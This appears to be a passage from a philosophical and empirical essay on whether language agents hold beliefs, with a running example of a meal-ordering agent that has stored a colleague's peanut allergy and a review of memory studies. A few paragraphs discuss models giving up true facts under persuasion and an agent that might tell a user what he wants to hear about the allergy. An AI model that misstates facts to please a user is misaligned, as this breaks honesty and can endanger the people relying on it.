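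Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990) defines believing P as being disposed to act as if P were the case, given one's circumstances. Those circumstances include one's own desires and needs, so belief depends on desire here too. An agent acting as if Dana is allergic to peanuts would order food without them if it wanted her to be safe, and food with them if it wanted to make her ill. Marcus also treats speech as just one kind of action. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) explains that, on her view, we should ask whether a patient genuinely believes what their utterances express, and that asking whether delusions are beliefs is unhelpful. Likewise, when an agent writes that Dana is allergic, this is some evidence that it believes so, but we also have to look at what it orders.

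A language agent's desires are easier to find out than a person's because they mostly come from its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a complication, since the desires we attribute to the agent may only reflect what a user typed, but it also makes the agent's beliefs easier to test. A developer can leave Dana's entry unchanged and replace the instruction to order safe lunches with one to pick the dish that would best test the restaurant's allergy warnings for her. An agent that believes she is allergic to peanuts should now choose the pad thai.

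### The dispositional profile

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has behavioural dispositions to say so when it is appropriate, to go to the fridge if they want a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. Their cognitive dispositions include a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. Their phenomenal dispositions are to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding the fridge empty. Each disposition has the form "if condition C holds, the person will, or probably will, enter state S".

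Nobody needs to write out the whole profile, which would be impossible, because people can work out what would be typical even of a belief that no one has ever held, such as that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard. According to Schwitzgebel, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. To believe P is to match the profile for P closely enough and in the right respects, and what counts as enough depends on the context. Someone who matches only part of the profile may have what he calls an in-between belief.

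The dispositions hold only if all else is equal. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but deny it because he is stingy, or keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel says such circumstances excuse Joe from showing the disposition. He doubts that any general rule separates excuses from real departures from the profile, but he says people consider how widely the person would depart from it in other situations and how much those situations matter. If Joe denies having beer and isn't lying, confused or under threat, he will probably also fail to look in the fridge when he wants a beer.

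The same reasoning applies to the meal agent. Suppose it has been instructed to keep health information private, and it refuses to tell a stranger whether Dana has any allergies. The refusal is excused because the agent still orders her safe food and warns the restaurant. But if it tells Tom for no apparent reason that Dana can eat anything, we should expect it to make similar mistakes when it orders.

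Some apparent exceptions are part of the profile. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel imagines someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. She would normally refuse to wear them, but she might choose them to put off an unwanted suitor, and that willingness is part of finding them hideous. An agent that picks the pad thai to test a restaurant's allergy warnings is a similar case.

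Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered person gets angry at minor provocations and takes a long time to cool off. Something in the brain causes this pattern, but being hot-tempered is just having the pattern. A person with a very different brain could be hot-tempered too. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of belief, so the entry about Dana could help cause the pattern that makes up a belief, but the entry would not be the belief.

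### Does belief require conscious experience?

Dispositionalists disagree about whether belief requires phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. Narrow versions of the theory allow a system to have beliefs without any conscious experience, while wide versions include experience in the dispositional profile of belief.

Schwitzgebel's own version of dispositionalism covers people's private inner lives as well as their outward behaviour. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) argues that an account of belief should include both because we care about both. If someone always said that plaid dungarees were hideous but felt delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she found them hideous. We would more readily say so of a paralysed person who had the right thoughts and feelings, because paralysis excuses the lack of behaviour.

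Cognitive dispositions could make the theory circular, because they involve other mental states. Believing that Dana is allergic disposes the agent to conclude that satay is unsafe for her, and that conclusion is another belief. To avoid the circularity, Schwitzgebel uses Ramsification, a technique he borrows from David Lewis. It takes a description of how all the states are connected and replaces every mental term with a variable. For the meal agent, the result might begin like this: there are states X and Y such that reading Dana's message tends to produce X, X together with a menu that lists peanuts tends to produce Y, and Y tends to produce an order without that dish. The words "belief" and "conclusion" no longer appear. On the wide theory, the full description would also mention experiences.

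If the wide theory is right and an AI agent has no conscious experience, it can be at best a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel expects people to go on disagreeing about whether AI systems are conscious, because the available theories rest on assumptions that their opponents can reasonably reject. People will still want to say what these systems "know" and "think", since this is a convenient way to predict what they will do. He therefore introduces the term belief*. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that can ultimately be explained in terms of behaviour. In effect, belief* is what a narrow dispositionalist means by belief. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually drop the star and just say "belief".

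### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions under which a language model might have the belief* that P. The table applies them to the meal agent.

| Condition for the belief* that P | What it requires when P is "Dana is allergic to peanuts" |
|---|---|
| The model consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly. | The agent answers "peanuts" when someone asks about Dana's allergies, however they word the question and whichever session they ask in. |
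| It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing. | When Tom asks whether Dana can share the satay platter, the agent mentions her allergy. |
| It rarely denies P, writes as if it did not know P, or denies what obviously follows from P. | It rarely writes that Dana can eat anything, that it has no dietary information about her, or that peanut brittle is fine for her. |
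| When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some Q that matters to its next outputs, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q a likely later output. | After reading that the pad thai contains peanuts, it concludes that Dana should not have it, or makes a plan that leaves it out. |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence against P. | Tom's repeated insistence that Dana is just fussy changes nothing, but a doctor's letter reporting that she has outgrown the allergy does. |

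None of the conditions is about a stored entry, so an agent could fail all five even with the sentence in its files, or meet them with the information in some other form. The conditions also have to be applied to the whole system, since the model on its own has no information about Dana.

The conditions concern text, but much of what matters about a meal agent is what it orders. We can extend the conditions to its orders, since it places them in writing. Schwitzgebel does something similar for robots. If someone secretly moves the pills a nursing robot is due to fetch, and the robot goes to the old drawer and then asks whether anybody has moved them, it is natural to say it believed* they were still there.

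Words such as "frequently" and "rarely" are deliberately vague, because Schwitzgebel thinks that an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. Oddly, this means that a meal agent that remembered a preference for green curry in 95 of 100 orders would count as having the belief* in most offices, but one that remembered a serious allergy in 95 of 100 would not. We might say instead that both agents have the belief* and that the second isn't safe to use. However, an office manager who asks whether the agent knows about the allergy may be asking whether it is safe to rely on.

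In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models didn't generally meet these conditions, because they made things up too often, changed their answers, lost track of what they had said and drew inconsistent conclusions. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes eggs and sometimes neither. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply, it first answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and settled on cobalt, which is correct. Schwitzgebel made an exception for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. The models were so stable about this that he thought it reasonable to say they had that belief*.

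### Are newer models more stable?

The first condition requires an agent to give the same answer however the question is worded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models, using trivia and mathematics problems with several carefully checked rewordings of each. Rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if about as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Up to 47 per cent of the questions got conflicting verdicts across their rewordings, such as correct for one and incorrect for another. The models were fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family among the newest. Some of the trivia was also very hard for them, and a model that doesn't know an answer may guess differently each time.

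More recent models did better on a small test of moral judgement. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of differently worded scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. When scenarios differed in demographic details, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 20 per cent of the sets without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 30 per cent. With it, both figures fell to 10 per cent.

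The fifth condition concerns how the agent responds to pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five well-known facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation used 20 tactics in turn, such as appeals to friendship and arguments that a model can't know anything because it learned only from text. None of the tactics provided evidence against the fact itself. A model counted as giving in if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement.

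Every October model gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked on earlier models, but all of them gave in at some point to philosophical arguments about knowledge. A person who couldn't answer such an argument might say so and still insist that the Earth is round. None of the models did this when they gave in, but Sokol and colleagues didn't test people in the same way.

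These results don't show that the newer models lack beliefs* about the shape of the Earth. Schwitzgebel requires only that the dispositions be fairly stable, and Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs. They also acknowledge that a model might have just been going along with the user. But if a user pushes a meal agent about Dana's allergy, one failure might be enough to cause harm.

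Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which beliefs will shift. Suppose a model gives equally strong support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure. They measure the stability of a belief P as follows:

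stability of P = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) ÷ (total number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other tested statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the lowest level of support at which the model counts as believing something. To estimate the probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activations and applied it to sentences of the form "Given x, P". A score of 0.88 means the estimated probability of P stays above t for 88 per cent of these statements.

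Across 12 open-weight models, typical scores were 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. When researchers challenged the models repeatedly in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more than stabler ones that had started with similar probabilities, in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject. So a confident answer about Dana's allergy would not show how the agent will respond when Tom disputes it. The agent may also have less support for the allergy than for facts about Paris, because many things it learned in training support those facts, while the allergy may rest on a single entry.

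### Why architecture might not matter

Schwitzgebel argues for his theory with a story about an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils, says something in its own language that seems to mean they are hideous, thinks less of anyone who wears them, and would buy a pair only as a joke. It has the same feelings and draws the same conclusions as a person who hates plaid dungarees, but its internal architecture is as different from ours as it could be. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would naturally say that it believes the dungarees are hideous.

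He also describes the reverse case. A future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box. But Andi says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, assumes that any giraffe as tall as a man is not a newborn, and is surprised when a zookeeper tells her otherwise. She isn't lying or confused about the words. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence, despite what the scanner found. The meal agent would be like Andi if a text search found an allergy entry in its memory but the entry made no difference to anything the agent did.

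The two stories count strongly against theories that require a human-like architecture, or that treat storage as enough for belief. They are less of a problem for representationalists who require a representation to play the right causal role. Those representationalists can say that the alien represents dungarees in some unfamiliar form, and that Andi's sentence doesn't play the role of belief. To rule out this reply, Schwitzgebel would need a believer with no suitable internal states. He mentions a being of solid balsa wood that behaves exactly like a believer, but grants that it is presumably physically impossible.

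His other main argument concerns why we care what people believe. You might want to know whether a friend thinks plaid dungarees are hideous so that you can choose her birthday present or work out what she privately thinks of your new boyfriend's clothes. Suppose we reserved "belief" for people with one kind of architecture and said that people with another kind merely "schmelieve" things. We would soon want a word for what the two groups have in common, and it would be more useful than the other two. Schwitzgebel thinks we should use "belief" for what they have in common.

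This seems right about Dana, who wants to know whether her lunch will be safe. A developer who has to fix the agent after a dangerous order also needs to know whether the program failed to retrieve the entry or the model ignored it. Schwitzgebel can reply that the developer cares about the architecture only because it affects what the agent will do next. He thinks we can study the architecture without making it part of the definition of belief, just as psychologists can study what causes extraversion in the brain without defining extraversion as a brain state.

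### Do beliefs have typical dispositions?

Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that most beliefs have no dispositional profile of their own. What people do because of a belief depends on their other beliefs, their desires and their situation. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates drank hemlock knowing it would kill him.

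Moore and Botterill think that dispositionalists choose unusually convenient examples. Believing that it is raining usually leads people to take an umbrella, because most people want to stay dry. But believing that it is 6:30 a.m. leads one person to go back to sleep and another to get up and catch a train. And believing that Napoleon died on St Helena has little regular connection with anything most people want. Perhaps people who believe it are disposed to say so if they want to be informative, but Moore and Botterill call a profile like that "lamentably thin". They compare defining a belief by its effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport. They conclude that beliefs are information, which people use in different ways depending on their other states.

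Their account fits a memory store well. The entry about Dana's allergy could lead the agent to change an order, warn a restaurant or do nothing, depending on its instructions. If the office closes its kitchen account and uses the agent only to book meeting rooms, the entry will remain in the store but stop affecting what the agent does.

Dispositionalists can answer much of this by including desires in the conditions of each disposition. Socrates did what someone who believed the cup contained hemlock would do if he was willing to carry out his own death sentence. Stalnaker's definition also covers both people at 6:30 a.m. with one short rule, since each is disposed to act in ways that would serve their desires if it were 6:30. Moore and Botterill object that desires are supposed to be dispositions too, so dispositionalists can't take them for granted in defining belief. But Stalnaker defines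 the two together, and Ramsification is designed for defining terms that depend on each other. Even the belief about Napoleon involves more dispositions than Moore and Botterill allow. Someone who has it would be surprised to read that he died in Moscow, would conclude that he died on an island, and would correct the date and place in a student's essay if they knew both.

The objection shows that nobody can list a belief's dispositions without considering what else the believer thinks and wants, but it is less successful as an argument that the dispositions are only effects of the belief. Moore and Botterill think people act in certain ways partly because their beliefs cause them to. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" needn't refer to a separate inner cause. A glass can break because it is fragile, even though its fragility is just its disposition to break.

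### Bradley and Blockhead

Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give reason to doubt Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that these agents have beliefs and desires.

He doubts whether the Smallville agents behave coherently enough for commonsense psychology to apply to them. The Valentine's Day party is a useful test. Of the twelve agents Isabella invited, seven didn't come. When Park and colleagues interviewed them, three said they had been too busy. The other four said they were interested in going, but they had made no plan to. People do this too, but if the agents did it often, it would be hard to explain their behaviour by their beliefs and desires.

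A dispositionalist should take this kind of evidence seriously, but it counts against those agents and their outdated model, not against the theory. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents now break a large task into parts, write a plan, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. This behaviour is much easier to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

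Better behaviour doesn't answer the doubt about architecture. Bradley raises the possibility that the agents resemble Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead's programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could keep up an intelligent conversation about peanut allergies, but it only looks up what to print. Most people think it understands nothing, although its verbal behaviour is the same as that of someone who understands the conversation.

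Blockhead is a serious problem for a narrow dispositionalist, who counts only outward behaviour. It seems to meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* if its list is complete enough, since the programmers can ensure that the replies are consistent and follow from one another. A wide dispositionalist can say that Blockhead lacks the experiences that go with belief. A narrow dispositionalist could accept that Blockhead has beliefs* and say that our intuition that it doesn't is about consciousness or understanding.

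No one could build Blockhead, however. If a user had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could go in 10⁹⁰ different ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system has to produce its replies without storing one for every possible conversation, and the evidence suggests that language models do more than look things up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training games covered only three of the four possible opening moves, but it played equally well in games that began with the fourth, which a table of its training games would not have included.

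This reply uses facts about what goes on inside a model. A dispositionalist can treat these facts as evidence about dispositions without making the architecture part of what belief is. Nobody can test a meal agent on every menu. But if it works out which dishes contain peanuts, we can expect it to handle a new menu, whereas an agent that relied on a fixed list of dishes might fail.

### Answers that change with the prompt

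Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one set of goals based on one view of the world. They add that an agent's behaviour depends on its original training, fine-tuning, developer's instructions and user's requests, with no clear order of priority.

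They suggest two possible replies. One is that each session with a model produces a different agent. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote for you on Monday. Each may be coherent enough to have its own beliefs and desires. But this reply is awkward for stored memories, which are supposed to carry information between sessions. If Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent are different, Dana's entry is more like a note that one leaves for the other than a belief that either keeps.

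The other reply is that the instability is only apparent. A model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because of it. If Tom complains about the menu and the meal agent tells him that Dana isn't really allergic, it may be saying what he wants to hear. A dispositionalist can accept this explanation, since a wish to please can excuse a false statement just as Joe's stinginess does. But then the rest of the agent's profile should fit the belief that Dana is allergic. It should still leave peanuts out of her lunch when Tom isn't watching, and tell the restaurant about her allergy. If it says one thing to Tom, another to Dana and orders at random, there is no reason to think that it has a hidden, stable belief.

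Representationalists also have to deal with instability, because they think a representation must play the right causal role to be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein question whether a representation can be a belief if it guides behaviour under one prompt but not under another. They still think representationalists will find it easier to settle whether language models have beliefs than interpretationists, who judge beliefs by how well they explain behaviour. Researchers have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but they can inspect everything that happens inside a model.

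## How far does stored text govern what agents do?

Researchers can delete one sentence from an agent's memory store, run the same task again and compare the results. They can also use the program's logs to follow an entry from retrieval to action. Nobody can do either with a person's memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers did this with coding agents, shopping agents, customer-service agents and an agent on a simulated island. Some entries made a large difference to what the agents did, while others made none, even when they were relevant and in the context.

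### From a message to an order

Suppose Dana mentions her peanut allergy in a message to the meal agent. Before that message can keep peanuts out of her lunch next month, the program has to save the fact and retrieve the entry when someone orders for her, and the model has to use the entry once it is in the context. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(the fact shapes the order) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

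Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program saves 90 per cent of facts like this one and retrieves a saved entry for 80 per cent of the orders where it is relevant, and that the model uses the entry in 75 per cent of the orders where it is in the context. Then only 54 per cent of relevant orders depend on what people told the agent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75), although no step fails more than a quarter of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise the figure only to 67.5 per cent.

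The 54 per cent is an average over very different cases. The program has to save a fact only once but has to retrieve it for every order. So one colleague in ten has an allergy that never affects an order, while the other nine have allergies that affect 60 per cent of their orders.

An agent can also order safe food by luck. Suppose, again inventing the number, that 70 per cent of the dishes it would choose without Dana's entry contain no peanuts. The agent uses the entry for 60 per cent of her orders and gets 70 per cent of the rest right by chance, so 88 per cent of her lunches are safe. If a developer deleted the entry, 70 per cent would still be safe. The difference is only 18 points, so an experiment that only counts safe lunches will understate how often the agent uses its memory.

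### Saving the fact

Many memory systems have a language model read each conversation and write down the facts worth keeping. *HaluMem* (2025) checked what several of these systems saved against a reference list. All but one saved less than 60 per cent of the listed facts, and every system scored below 62 per cent for the accuracy of what it saved. Newer systems do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports that, on the medium-length version of the same test, a small model trained for the job saved 97 per cent of the reference facts and made 95 per cent of the updates correctly.

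A model that rewrites conversations for storage can lose information. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, stored the same long conversations as raw excerpts, as extracted facts and as summaries. With ordinary embedding retrieval, GPT-5-mini answered 78 per cent of questions correctly from the excerpts, 72 per cent from the facts and 70 per cent from the summaries. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found a larger loss with an agent that fixed computer systems. When they used a language model instead of hand-written rules to extract facts, the agent's success on tasks that needed several remembered facts fell from 100 to 40 per cent.

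A fact can also disappear before the program tries to save it. As a model reads, it builds up a cache, a numerical record of the text so far, which developers sometimes compress to use less computer memory. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tested the effect of this compression on 100 conversations of thirty rounds each, in which the user mentioned two safety-critical facts, such as a drug allergy, among requests about reminders and shopping lists. When the cache was compressed before the final question arrived, none of the methods kept the allergy. One method had ranked the allergy above most of the conversation, but after it reserved space for the opening and the latest messages, it had room for only about seven more blocks of text. The assistant remained coherent and asked the user for the information again. The cache is separate from an agent's memory store, but an agent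 that writes its notes at the end of a long session could lose Dana's allergy in this way.

### Retrieving the entry

Yuan and colleagues also separated failures of retrieval from failures of use. They asked 1,540 questions about ten conversations of about 600 turns each, with five retrieved entries in the context each time. A second model judged whether each entry was relevant and why each wrong answer was wrong. Depending on the set-up, retrieval failures led to wrong answers on 11 to 46 per cent of all questions, and failures to use a relevant entry did so on only 4 to 8 per cent. The retrieval figures include some failures to save the necessary detail in the stored text, which Yuan and colleagues counted as retrieval failures.

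Average accuracy varied widely with the search method. It was 57 per cent with keyword search, 73 per cent with embeddings, and 77 per cent when the program pooled the results of both and had GPT-5.2 pick the best. Excluding the questions that failed at retrieval, GPT-5-mini got roughly 8 to 12 per cent wrong, so the last factor in the product is about 0.9 for this kind of question answering.

Answering these questions is easier than ordering lunch in one respect, because a question about an allergy already mentions allergies. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests agents on requests that don't mention the relevant fact. In one case, the user has told the agent about a tree nut allergy and later brings up macarons. The agent should warn the user because macarons usually contain almond flour. But neither the stored sentence nor the request mentions almonds, so a program that searches for similar texts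 may not connect the two.

*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) describes a system that looks for such gaps in advance. The system had stored one user's severe nut allergy and love of baking as separate, unlinked facts. When it tested itself with a query about baking, its retrieval score was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and irrelevant entries. It then merged the two facts into a new entry recording that the user loves baking and that all recipes must avoid nuts. The score rose to 0.94, and when the user later asked for a quick snack recipe, the system avoided nuts. This is a single example, but it shows that whether an allergy reaches the context can depend on which other facts are in the same entry.

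*Mem2ActBench* (2026) tested whether agents could fill in the details of a software command from memory. With stronger memory systems, a larger share of the errors came from the model failing to use evidence the system had retrieved, though missed retrievals were still the largest category.

### Using the entry

Answering a question from an entry may be easier than acting on it. Mishra and Mishra tested action directly, in customer service, computer operations and personal assistance. For example, in an early session, a simulated user might agree with the agent on a partial refund and tell it not to pay yet. In a later session, the agent had to pay the agreed amount, and an automatic check ensured that it could find the amount only in its memory. Agents without memory failed all of these tasks. With memory, they succeeded on 55 to 100 per cent of the simplest ones.

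In the hardest tasks, the user had changed the amount between sessions. An agent running gpt-4.1-mini with embedding retrieval had the correct, latest value in its context in 55 sessions, and acted on it in 30 of them. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Mishra and Mishra counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's commands. When a person checked 100 cases, all seven disagreements were uses the automatic count had missed, mostly because the agent had changed the format. Old values often sat beside new ones in the context, which made the choice harder. But even with full transcripts of the earlier sessions, the agent ignored up to half of the facts in tasks that needed several of them.

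A study of a newer model found an even larger share of unused entries. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 attempts by a coding agent to fix faults in real software, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and three memory systems. A second model checked the record of each attempt for actions that depended on something specific in an entry. It counted an action as use only if the agent's instructions, earlier plans and other information didn't already explain it. Most entries that reached the context were irrelevant. The agent left 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant ones unused, depending on the memory system.

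Some of these entries repeated what the agent could already see, so ignoring them did no harm. But about half of the unused relevant entries in two of the systems, and 90 per cent in the third, contained information new to the agent. Of the 714 entries the agent did act on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest had no effect or an unclear one.

The success rates, which measured how often faults were repaired, did not show these effects and stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without memory. Many attempts failed even though an entry had helped along the way, and 5 of the 16 attempts with a harmful entry still succeeded.

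These figures don't mean that a meal agent would ignore an allergy most of the time. A capable programmer can often fix a fault without advice from an earlier project, so an entry can be new and relevant but unnecessary. The refund in Mishra and Mishra's tests is more like Dana's allergy, because the agent couldn't work it out from anything else.

### Deleting and swapping entries

Xu and colleagues inferred from the record what each entry had influenced, without rerunning the attempts. To find out what an agent would have done without an entry, someone has to remove that entry and run the agent again.

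Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested how stored text affects agents on a simulated island with blocks and other objects. Thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, spent thirty hours there without an assigned task. The program cleared each agent's context every hour, and only the text files it had written carried over. The researchers then gave the agents hour-long tasks and compared them with thirteen agents whose memory files were blank. Both groups ran the same model, so any difference had to come from the files. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the agents with blank files.

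The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task. The agent built an average of two towers without the notes and six with them, and its scores on the three other tasks didn't change. They also erased the trick of throwing a block in mid-jump from another agent's files. That agent then took 19 minutes, instead of 60 seconds, to land a block on the island's highest point. But it got better at moving as many objects as possible to that point, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower but more reliable.

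These are among the clearest cases of stored text controlling what an agent does, because the effects were large and limited to the relevant tasks. However, Cloos and colleagues chose three agents because of their notes, so the results show that an entry can have such effects but not that a typical entry does.

Deleting text also changes the length and layout of the context, which might itself affect the model. Swapping in different text is one way to check. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to keep notes in files during long tasks in which the program periodically replaces the context. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points when they blanked the files at the first replacement, and by 11.5 points when they substituted files from a different task. The agent still had notes to read in the second case, so it needed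 the right content. But they had trained the model to rely on its files, and an agent without such training might depend on them less.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues got a very different result with more general notes. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), they tested 13 models in nine environments, including web shopping, household tasks and exam questions. Some agents could consult raw records of earlier attempts, and some could consult short lessons drawn from those attempts. The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied, corrupted or swapped the lessons, or replaced them with strings of symbols.

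On most tasks, emptying or swapping the raw records seriously hurt performance, while interfering with the lessons changed little. The same was true of recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. One agent design used only lessons, and removing them lowered its success in all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent benefited from having a block of text in that position, or from its style, rather than from what the lessons said. Many of the lessons were vague, such as advice to look up the exact name when search results conflict. A memory like "Dana is allergic to peanuts" is much more specific, and a model can't guess it, so an agent may well make better use of it.

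If removing an entry changes an agent's behaviour and a harmless edit does not, the entry had an effect. If removing it changes nothing, the agent may have ignored the entry, or it may have had the same information from another source. Suppose a developer deletes "Dana is allergic to peanuts" and the meal agent still avoids peanuts. The store may also contain "Asked Lotus to leave the peanuts off Dana's pad thai because of her allergy". A developer who deleted only one entry at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither mattered, even though deleting both would change the agent's behaviour. This is presumably why Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of a technique from both of the agent's memory files.

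An erased memory can also come back. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) points out that when researchers clear a robot's memory during a task, it fills up again with whatever the robot observes next. If the restaurant's next message to the meal agent mentions Dana's allergy, the program may save the fact again.

Even when an intervention changes behaviour, the agent may not have been using the relevant fact. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that reading from memory modestly improved a robot's success under one test condition. But resampling the memory's contents did not change detectably more outcomes than permuting them, so the experiment couldn't show that the robot was using the fact relevant to its task. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory research on brains and language models, notes that nobody can yet trace the complete causal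 path from one representation to complex behaviour in either. Researchers can show that deleting Dana's entry leads to orders with peanuts, even if they don't know how the model gets from the sentence to the order.

### Outdated entries

When a fact changes, an agent's success depends heavily on what the program does with the old entry, as Mishra and Mishra's tasks with changed values show. The table gives success rates for three models, with their range across the three kinds of work.

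| How the memory handles a changed fact | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both entries and retrieves by similarity | 30–95% | 45–70% | 37–70% |
| Has a model rewrite a summary after each session | 100% | 90–100% | 80–100% |
| Overwrites the old value in a list of facts | 70–100% | 90–100% | 90–93% |

Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, showed the same pattern in a smaller test on customer service. It succeeded on 75 per cent of the tasks with similarity retrieval and on all of them with either of the other methods. When retrieval put both values in the context, the entries had no dates to help the agents decide between them. The agents sometimes chose the old value, sometimes asked the user and sometimes averaged the two. All three models in the table had perfect scores when they could read full transcripts of the earlier sessions in order.

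*StaleBench* (2026) also found that dates and order matter. It compared two memory systems that ranked the same entry first for every query. When the context didn't show dates, answer accuracy still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. Even when a system puts the current fact at the top of its results, an old one further down can lead the model to a wrong answer.

Removing the old entry avoids this problem. In a test with 300 queries about changed facts, *TEPA* (2026) reports 58 per cent correct answers when the memory only added entries, and 89 per cent when it withdrew old ones. A simple rule that kept only the latest value for each fact did equally well. This rule works only if the system can tell that two entries are about the same thing, which is easy if both give Dana's desk number. It is harder if the new entry reads "Dana has moved to the Berlin office" and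 the old one is about where to leave her lunch. *STALE* (2026), which tested 400 scenarios where new information implicitly undermines an old memory, found that models had particular difficulty with updates that have such knock-on effects. It also found that a model could recognise a memory as out of date and still fail to apply the new information.

### When an entry conflicts with training

Everything in the context competes with what the model learned in training. If an entry records that Lotus makes its satay sauce without peanuts, the agent has to weigh that against what it learned about satay sauce in general, which is that it contains peanuts.

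An agent's stored text often agrees with what its model learned in training, and then it is hard to tell which one the agent relied on. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on questions that required combining several facts. It answered 62 per cent of one set correctly with its stored experience intact, and 63 to 65 per cent after the researchers emptied, shuffled or swapped that experience. The model's training seems to have been enough for the questions it could answer.

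*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) used a control without any memory to look for this effect. It asked a model 100 questions about a list of facts. For 26 of the questions, the list contained only one answer, and for the other 74 it contained an old value and a newer, invented one. Without the list, the model answered 19 of the 26 correctly, presumably from training, and none of the 74. With the whole list in its context, it answered all 26 correctly but only 11 of the 74, so it usually failed to use the newer value. It may have followed the older entry, its training or both, because an older entry that matches common knowledge also matches what the model learned in training.

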